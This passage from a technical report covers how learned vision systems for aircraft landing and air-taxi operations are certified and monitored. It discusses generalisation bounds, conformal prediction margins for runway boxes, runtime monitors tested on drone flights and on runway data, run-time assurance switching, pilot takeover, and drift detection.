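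Developers of learned vision systems can adopt this division of work between simulation and flight, and the separate targets for average and worst conditions. The 80% rule is harder to apply, because engineers understand how stronger wind pushes an aircraft off its path, whereas a detector can lose most of its performance with a small increase in fog. Landings in 5 kilometres of visibility are therefore little evidence of performance at 4 kilometres, unless tests in between show a gradual change.

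Computing time is manageable. Three million approaches with 400 images each would need about 1.2 billion images. At the 2 to 5 seconds per image that LARD 2.0 took, a thousand machines could render them in roughly one to two and a half months. The larger problem is that there is no accepted model of what a camera sees in bad weather, comparable to the wind models. The automatic-landing guidance mentions a fog model only for simulator tests of landing systems that guide the pilot through a head-up display, and the applicant has to propose that model and get EASA to accept it.

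The old method is better suited to the part of the system that comes after the network. Balduzzi and colleagues treat the network as a sensor with measurable errors. Engineers could put those errors into a landing simulation in place of radio signal errors and run millions of landings without rendering images. The error model would have to include long runs of similar errors and a constant bias at some runways, because independent random errors largely cancel out when later software smooths the results. Developers would still need real images to measure the errors in each kind of weather.

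### Generalisation bounds

Under Objective LM-04, EASA asks applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A bound limits the gap between the error measured during development, E_in, and the expected error in operation, E_out. It is a statement of probability:

P(|E_out − E_in| < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the developer tolerates, and δ is the chance that the data were too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold. Objective LM-14 requires the applicant to verify the bound with the test set.

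One family of bounds uses the complexity of the model. EASA gives an example based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which measures how many examples a type of model can fit whatever their labels. With n training examples, the gap is smaller than:

√((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

For a simple model with a VC dimension (d) of 10 and 100,000 training examples, the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate on new data is below about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions. With d = 1 million and a million examples, the bound on the gap is 83 points, so a network that made no errors in training could still be wrong on up to 83% of new cases. With d = 10 million, reducing the bound to 1 point takes about 1.2 trillion examples.

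These bounds are loose because they cover every model of that type, including one that has only memorised its training data. Newer bounds use properties of the trained network, such as how compressible it is, but Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guaranteed little more than 5% accuracy for an image classifier that scored 65% on validation data. The MLEAP Consortium obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks in aviation examples and inconclusive ones for deep networks. It also warns that some complexity measures give better scores to networks that generalise worse.

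For now, EASA accepts bounds that rely on a large separate test set and don't depend on the model's complexity. For pass-or-fail results, a standard bound on the gap between the measured and true failure rates is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of tests and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 3,000 tests and 95% confidence, the bound is 2.5 percentage points. The zero-failure bound is about 25 times tighter for the same number of tests, but it applies only if no test fails.

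Balduzzi and colleagues calculated such a guarantee for their runway network's average errors, measured in units of the network's own estimated uncertainty. For illustration, they assumed that a million test images would give the same results as their validation images. Each average was then accurate to within 0.03 units, with a 1-in-10-million chance that any of them was off by more. The calculation treats the images as independent. If the million images provide only as much information as 2,450 independent samples, one for each approach they come from, the margin grows about 20-fold to 0.6 units, which is larger than any of the six average errors in the example.

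### Conformal prediction

The landing system's second stage needs the whole runway in the cropped image, because position estimates become unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible. Conformal prediction enlarges the detector's boxes so that they contain the whole runway in a chosen share of images. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two small detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, without retraining them.

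The method needs n labelled calibration images that the detector has not seen in training. For each image and each side of the box, the developer measures how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one, with a negative value if it lies inside. The developer sorts these errors separately for each side and chooses the one in position k:

k = (1 − α/4) × (n + 1), rounded up

Here α is the share of boxes that may miss part of the runway, and it is divided by 4 as a Bonferroni correction for the four sides. With 999 images and α = 0.3, k is 925. If the 925th smallest error for the left edge is 12 pixels, the system moves the left edge of every future box outwards by 12 pixels.

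The rule works because a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of errors. The chance that its error exceeds the chosen value is therefore at most α/4 on a given side and at most α on at least one of the four sides. The errors needn't follow a particular distribution, but near-duplicate images from a few approaches would break the rule. If k is larger than n, no finite margin is large enough, so a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 3,999 calibration images.

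Zouzou and colleagues used the first LARD dataset, whose test set has 2,315 real and generated images, and chose a target of 70%. They tried a fixed margin in pixels and one proportional to the size of the box.

| Detector and margin | Boxes that contain the whole runway | Average shift per side | Average increase in box size (square root of area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 16% |
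| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 13% |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 13% |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 11% |

All four versions exceeded the target, probably because the Bonferroni correction is cautious. Enlarging the boxes made a large difference to the second stage. Before enlargement, YOLOv5 had a mean average precision of 96.9%, but only 0.8% under a stricter score that also requires the box to contain the whole runway. Adding a fixed margin raised the stricter score to 56.9% and lowered the ordinary one to 92.7%.

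A 70% target allows three boxes in ten to cut off part of the runway. A stricter target requires larger margins, and fixed margins enlarge the boxes around distant runways proportionally most, because those boxes are smaller. Adding 10 pixels to each side makes a 200-pixel box 10% wider but doubles the width of a 20-pixel one. The guarantee also doesn't cover runways the detector misses, because there is no box to enlarge.

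### When the weather differs from the calibration images

The guarantee holds on average over conditions like those in the calibration set. Even if operating conditions match that set, a 95% target can be met when the box misses part of the runway in every foggy image, if fog makes up 1% of the images.

A shift in conditions can also lower average coverage below the guaranteed level. Suppose the errors on each side of the box follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels on clear days. A margin of 9.8 pixels covers 97.5% of the errors on one side and, if the sides are independent, about 90% of runways on all four. If haze doubles the standard deviation, the same margin covers 84% of the errors on each side and only 49% of runways on all four. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the calibration data match the test conditions,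 but they did not test a deliberate shift, such as calibrating in clear weather and testing in haze.

Reweighting corrects for a change in how common each condition is. The developer weights each calibration image by the frequency of its conditions in operation, divided by their frequency in the calibration set. If 20 of 1,000 calibration images are hazy and half of all approaches in service will be, each hazy image gets a weight of 25 and each clear one about 0.5. The developer then uses the weighted ranking of errors to set the margin.

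With these weights, the 1,000 images carry about as much information as 78 equally weighted ones. For a 90% target, or 97.5% for each side of the box, the margin for a hazy approach is essentially the largest error among the 20 hazy images. A slightly stricter target would require an unlimited box. Reweighting makes more appropriate use of the few hazy images, but it can't replace the missing ones, and it can't help if the set contains no hazy images.

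Reweighting calibration images assumes that the relation between images and errors stays the same within each condition. If the developer weights images by visibility alone and the new airport has both haze and low sun, the weights correct for the haze but not the glare. Reweighting is most useful for moving a detector between airports with different shares of well-tested weather, and is a poor basis for extending the operational design domain into weather that the calibration set barely contains.

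The margin could also vary from image to image. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network that estimates the uncertainty of each runway point it locates. Zouzou and colleagues suggest applying conformal prediction to the outputs of models that estimate uncertainty, so a hazy image could get a larger margin than a clear one. This helps only if the estimated uncertainty increases with the actual error, and Daedalean's network greatly underestimated its errors on unfamiliar runways.

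## Monitoring the limits in operation

An approved component may still encounter fog that its developers excluded or a dirty lens that they never considered. A runtime monitor checks for such conditions during operation. EASA sets three monitoring objectives in Issue 02 of its guidance. Under EXP-05, the system must be able to check that its inputs are within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution. Under EXP-06, it must be able to check that its outputs are within specified performance limits. EXP-07 covers the confidence value that a related objective, EXP-04, requires for each output.

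The right response to the monitor's alarm depends on which limit the aircraft has crossed. If conditions are outside the learned component's ODD but inside the operational domain (OD) of the whole system, another function has to take over the component's work. Outside the OD, EASA accepts that the system cannot perform its task, and alerts and procedures have to keep the flight safe.

### Three kinds of monitor

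An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares measured conditions, such as position or visibility, with the declared limits. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor compares the input itself with the training data. An output monitor checks for signs that the model has made an error, such as low confidence or a runway bounding box that has an impossible shape or jumps between images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* also classifies monitors of the network's internal values as output monitors.

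An input can pass the operational design domain (ODD) check and fail the out-of-distribution (OOD) check, or the reverse. Suppose a runway detector's ODD covers approaches within 3 degrees of the centreline. An aircraft 5 degrees to one side in clear air fails the ODD check, but its image can still pass the OOD check if its brightness and contrast match the training images. If the lens has an oily film, an aircraft on the centreline passes the ODD check but fails the OOD check. If the position and image are both normal but the detector draws its box around a parallel taxiway, only an output check can catch the error, for example by comparing the box with where the runway should appear.

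ODD monitors are the easiest to certify because they apply written rules. But they need a measurement of every parameter, and visibility along the camera's line of sight is hard to measure in flight. Output monitors that rely on confidence can miss errors because a network can give a wrong output with high confidence, as Daedalean's often did on unfamiliar runways.

### Measuring distance from the training data

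In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) reduce each image to four numbers between 0 and 1: brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. The edge value is the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply. Entropy describes how widely the pixels spread over the 256 grey levels, and the team uses it in place of contrast, which has no standard measure. Entropy responds weakly to haze. If an image uses all 256 levels equally, its entropy is 8 bits, or 1 on the scale. If haze compresses the same image into 64 levels, it loses three-quarters of its contrast, but its entropy falls only to 6 bits, or 0.75.

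The simplest check fits a curve to the training values of each property and rejects images in its extreme tails. It can miss unusual combinations, so the team also uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the properties vary together:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of properties of the new image, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. For two properties with a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

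D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations from the average. As an example, suppose brightness in the training images averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, edges average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the correlation between them is 0.8 because sunny scenes are also sharper.

| Image | Brightness | Edges | z₁, z₂ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
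| Sunny and sharp | 0.65 | 0.375 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Bright and washed out | 0.65 | 0.225 | 1.5, −1.5 | 4.7 |

Both images are 1.5 standard deviations from the average on each property, so a monitor that checked each property separately would accept them. If the two properties follow a joint normal distribution, 99% of training images have a D below 3.0. A monitor with that cutoff accepts the sunny image and rejects the washed-out one, which haze or glare could have caused.

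### DLR's drone flights

Torens and colleagues at DLR tested ODD and OOD monitors on a six-rotor drone standing in for an air taxi. The air taxi must not land if anyone is on the landing site, so a detector checked for people in images from a camera under the drone. The detector was YOLOv7-tiny, a small network trained on a public set of aerial images and on pictures from earlier flights.

Its ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of straight down, and a fenced area of the airfield at Cochstedt. The fence kept the background uniform, since grass, trees and cars make people harder to detect. The monitor calculated height by subtracting the terrain elevation on a stored map from the altitude given by satellite navigation.

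The team made 12 flights in October 2022 over the same waypoints, some of them deliberately outside the ODD.

| Flights | Height | Speed | Camera | Against the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Inside |
| 3 | 20 m, then 30 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Inside, at the lower height limit |
| 4 | 20 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | Too fast |
| 5 | 80 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Too high |
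| 6 | 10 m | 5 m/s | Straight down | Too low |
| 9, 10 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Tilted 45° forward, then back | Wrong angle |
| 11 | 15 m | 15 m/s | Straight down | Too low and too fast |
| 12 | 40 m | 5 m/s | Straight down, tape on the lens | Inside |

The flights produced 6,993 images. The team chose 587 at random and labelled 684 objects in them by hand. On all 587 images, the detector's precision was 0.74 and its recall was 0.51. On the images inside the ODD, its precision was 0.96 and its recall was 0.87.

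The improvement is large, but most of the excluded flights were far beyond a limit. No flight was planned at a height between 40 and 80 metres, so the results give little evidence that 50 metres is the right upper limit. They also don't separate the effects of height, speed and camera angle. Even inside the ODD, the detector missed 13% of the objects, which is a lot for a function meant to stop an aircraft from landing on someone.

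On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape blurred the picture while the height, speed, angle and position all stayed within limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy were about the same as on the other flights, and only the edge value changed. It was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 without it, so any cutoff between those values would have separated the two groups. Three layers of tape are an extreme case, however, and a few raindrops or a thin film of dirt would probably give values closer to the normal range.

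The flights provide no evidence about monitoring haze or rain, because they took place in daylight and good weather and the OD contained no numerical weather limits. Mannequins on grey base plates stood in for people, and they did not walk or crouch. The team calculated the gains by filtering recorded images after the flights, and the monitors had no connection to the autopilot. The detector and its monitors ran on the same computer, whereas a certified design would need independent hardware so that one fault could not disable both.

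### Comparing monitors for runway detection

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests one monitor of each kind on the same runway detector. The researchers started with 12,212 generated training images from the first LARD dataset and found that 64% were inside the approach cone that defined their ODD. They removed the rest and trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 22 runways, keeping five more for validation. The test set had 2,212 generated images of 79 other runways, and some of these images were outside the cone.

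The monitors work in sequence. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. It does not check weather, because the dataset has no weather records. The second applies DLR's four image properties, one at a time. The third checks values from the network's last layer before the output. During development, it encloses the values from correct detections in boxes, and in operation it rejects any detection whose values fall outside them.

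The researchers counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew any wrong box, with an IoU threshold of 0.7. Safety gain is the percentage of all images that have errors and are rejected by the monitor, residual hazard is the percentage that have errors and are accepted, and availability cost is the percentage that have correct results but are rejected. The last column below is the residual hazard divided by the share of images the monitor accepts.

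| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, and they mostly caught different ones. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Of the results that a pilot would still receive, 17.7% would be wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The output monitor was the most selective, and 38% of the images it rejected contained errors. Of the images the ODD monitor rejected, 22% contained errors, which is barely above the detector's overall error rate.

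This probably differs from DLR's result because many of the excluded runway images were only slightly outside the cone, where a detector can still work. Bougacha and colleagues saw the same effect with their own detector. An ODD monitor is a poor way to find individual errors, but it is useful because it enforces the conditions for which test evidence exists, even if the detector also works beyond them.

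In a second experiment, the researchers added fog, blur, noise or extra brightness to the test images at three strengths. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect these changes. The table shows some of the results for the other two monitors, again as shares of all images.

| Change to the image | Detector errors | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct results rejected | Output: errors caught | Output: correct results rejected |
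|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In heavy fog, the OOD monitor caught nearly every error by rejecting 95% of the images. The detector was still right on 71% of them, so the monitor was reacting to the fog rather than to the errors. With medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor missed about 85% of the errors, perhaps because this blur moves neighbouring pixels around and leaves many edges in the picture. The edge measure that clearly detected DLR's tape is therefore not a general test for blur. The output monitor did worst in heavy noise, where it mattered most, and caught only 6% of the errors.

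The researchers consider the high rejection rate in fog acceptable because foggy images are rare. That is reasonable for a detector whose ODD excludes fog, but a developer who wanted to use it in light fog would need a different monitor. The researchers also conclude that the monitored detector's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Missed breaches and lost availability

Making a monitor's cutoff stricter reduces missed breaches but increases false alarms. Suppose 2% of 10,000 approaches are outside the limits, and a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the approaches within the limits. It catches 190 breaches, misses 10 and raises 490 false alarms, so 72% of its alarms are false. If the monitor's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a cutoff strict enough to catch 99% of breaches would wrongly reject about 17% of the permitted approaches.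 It would then miss 2 breaches and raise about 1,670 false alarms, or nearly 150 extra false alarms for each extra breach caught.

Whether the stricter cutoff is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. If the detector gives wrong guidance on one breach in ten, the stricter cutoff prevents about one case of wrong guidance in 10,000 approaches. For an advisory display, 1,200 more interruptions would be a serious drawback, and crews might start to ignore the alarms. The extra interruptions might be acceptable for a system that lands the aircraft by itself, provided the backup is safe.

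A monitor also should not raise an alarm each time it rejects a single image. An approach can produce 400 images, and with a false rejection rate of 1% per image, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 98% if the images were independent. Requiring ten rejections in a row prevents most false alarms from isolated rejections and, at six images a second, delays the alarm by less than two seconds. It does not help against low sun or a dirty lens, which can cause false rejections in every image for minutes. DLR's display instead shows the pilot a warning light and the number of images rejected in the last 30 seconds.

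### Switching to a simpler function

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes an automatic way to respond to a breach, called run-time assurance. A monitor supervises a complex function, which may be a learned component. If the monitor detects that the function is about to take the aircraft outside its safe limits, a switch passes control to a simpler recovery function that engineers can verify by ordinary means.

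One of the standard's examples, automatic ground collision avoidance, does not involve machine learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a student pilot whose aircraft was descending through 9,000 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The automatic system pulled the aircraft out of its descent as the instructor called for the third time.

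Engineers have also put Boeing's TaxiNet inside such an arrangement. Torens and colleagues report that the version by Cofer and colleagues uses computer vision, position sensors and inertial sensors to detect large deviations from the centreline. The monitor does not have to identify the cause of the network's failure, such as a shadow or a crossing runway. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) similarly aims to let a learned component behave unexpectedly without affecting safety. This works only if the monitor has a source of information that does not fail when the camera does. Position and inertial sensors meet that condition, but a vision-based monitor may not, and Torens and colleagues found little detail on how the system checks its video.

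A second taxiing system, by He, Schumann and colleagues, also monitors the causes of declining performance. It sets fixed limits for time of day, image blur and dirt, and switches to another network or a conventional controller when performance declines. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) describes autonomous taxiing as a task done without pilot input, even in low visibility, at night and in rain, so the backup has to be automatic too.

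The system has to switch before the aircraft reaches the limit. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second and pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline moves sideways at 0.87 metres per second. If switching and correcting the heading take 3 seconds, it can drift up to 2.6 metres further. To keep the aircraft within 10 metres of the centreline, the system has to switch by the time it is 7.4 metres away. Torens and colleagues note that F3269 leaves such thresholds to the developer. They also call it a major gap that F3269 does not explain how run-time assurance fits with the assurance levels that aviation assigns to equipment.

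When conditions hover around a limit, the system can switch on and off repeatedly. If the limit is 3 kilometres of visibility and the measured value alternates between 2.9 and 3.1, the function could turn on and off every minute. A common remedy is to use two thresholds, for example switching off below 3 kilometres and on again only after visibility has stayed above 3.5 for five minutes. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, also discuss how to avoid frequent switching, and recommend that functions degrade gradually so that users do not lose everything at once without warning.

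Some designs switch to recovery and never return to normal control. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested a trained switching rule for this case and left the return to normal control to future work. In a detailed flight simulator, the trained rule consistently outperformed one written by engineers. However, a trained rule is another learned component, so it has its own limits to specify and monitor.

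EASA gives run-time assurance a smaller role than ASTM does. ASTM presents it as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. EASA accepts a monitor and a conventional backup to cover the remaining risk if an applicant cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability. The applicant must still complete the safety assessment, including for the monitor and the backup.

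### Can a person take over?

Many designs use a pilot or controller as the backup. EASA's EXP-18 requires training and procedures for the monitor's alarms, and EXP-19 requires a warning early enough for the person to act. EASA (2026) also cautioned in a September paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

A warning has to allow for the age of the measurement as well as the crew's reaction time. Suppose visibility can fall by 200 metres a minute, the airport's latest report can be five minutes old, and the crew need one minute to prepare. Visibility could then drop by 1.2 kilometres between the report and the moment the crew are ready, so a system with a limit of 3 kilometres should warn them when the reported visibility falls to 4.2 kilometres.

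In some conditions, a pilot can see more than the camera. In the FAA's flights with Daedalean, the camera system did not engage on the last dusk landing, although the pilots could see the runway. In dense fog, neither the pilot nor the camera can see it. An airliner 500 metres before the threshold is about 7 seconds from crossing it, so a pilot who has been watching a display until then has little time to find the runway outside. The pilot can still climb away, because that does not require a view of the ground. The safe response to a breach in fog is therefore usually to abandon the landing rather than continue it by hand, so the aircraft needs enough fuel to reach another airport with better weather.

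A remote pilot is in a weaker position. In DLR's design, the pilot backs up the detector by checking the camera image for people on the landing site, but tape, dirt or haze that defeats the detector also spoils that image. A second camera would help with tape and dirt, but in haze the pilot needs another source of information, such as radar or someone on the ground. DLR also lists hovering and diverting to another landing site as responses, though Torens and colleagues warn that false alarms at many sites at once could use up these options. Real fog over a city could have the same effect.

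Traffic limits create a similar problem for controllers. The example conflict-resolution tool has a limit of 14 aircraft, so its advice would stop when the fifteenth entered the sector, when the controller is busiest. If one aircraft enters every 90 seconds and none leaves, a warning at 12 aircraft gives the controller four and a half minutes to turn traffic away from the sector. That is enough time to call the neighbouring sector, but not for ground delays, which take effect much later. Conventional conflict detection should continue to work above the limit, and controllers need regular practice working without the tool's advice.

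### Recording and slow drift

Under EXP-09, the system must record enough data to explain its behaviour afterwards. Recording must start no later than the system does and continue for as long as it operates. EASA names three uses for the data: airlines monitor whether their crews are using the system safely, developers check whether it still behaves as expected, and accident investigators reconstruct what happened. Only the last use requires a crash-protected recorder on the aircraft. Under EXP-08, the record must also include the monitors' results.

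Storing every image from a camera system would be expensive. At one byte per pixel, 400 12-megapixel images from a single approach take up 4.8 gigabytes. EASA asks for the sequence of inputs and outputs during each deviation and, as far as possible, before it. A recorder could meet this by holding the last minute or so of images in memory and saving them only after an alarm. It would store the four image properties and the runway boxes for the whole flight. It should also save images from some ordinary approaches, chosen at random, because otherwise the developer would have no images of errors that the monitors missed.

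These records can reveal drift, a slow change in conditions after approval. The model is frozen, but airports repaint runways, camera lenses age and traffic grows. Each input may still be within limits while the overall mix moves away from the test data. Under SA-03, the applicant must therefore define measures, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For example, if a monitor rejected 1% of approaches at approval, it should reject about 100 in a month with 10,000 approaches. If approaches were independent, the standard deviation would be about 10, so a count of 130 would be a reason to investigate. Real counts vary more because foggy approaches cluster on a few days, so the developer should base the threshold on the variation between past months.

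The developer cannot tell from the rejection rate alone, whether it is rising or steady, if the detector is still accurate. For landing, the developer can compare the camera's guidance with satellite or radio guidance after each flight. Traffic forecasts are easier to check because the true arrival times are available within hours. A change as abrupt as the 2020 traffic collapse would cross almost any threshold immediately, but gradual growth is harder to notice. At 3% growth a year, a sector that peaks at 11 aircraft reaches 14 after about eight years without an unusual month.

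### Evidence for wider limits

Service records come almost entirely from inside the limits, so years without an incident do not justify extending the limits. To gather evidence outside them, the developer can run the component there without anyone using its output. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's proposed Issue 03, the new guidance allows for such "shadow operations".

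Suppose a developer wants to lower a visibility limit from 4.5 to 4 kilometres and must show a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 in the new band. That takes about 300 independent approaches without a failure. If 0.5% of approaches fall in the band, 100 airliners that each land four times a day would make two such approaches a day, or 300 in five months. Data collection would have to last longer to include enough separate hazy days at several airports.

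A developer can use a simulation framework like Torens and Gupta's to decide where to look first, but still needs flights in the new band.

If the developer retrains the detector for the wider domain, it needs testing again in the old conditions, because the added training can lower its scores there. The monitors also need new settings, since an OOD monitor that rejects foggy images would keep rejecting them after the detector had learned to handle them. These settings need their own tests for missed breaches and false alarms. EASA expects that organisations may also need new criteria for classifying changes to approved designs that contain AI, which would determine how much of this evidence the agency reviews before the wider limits take effect.
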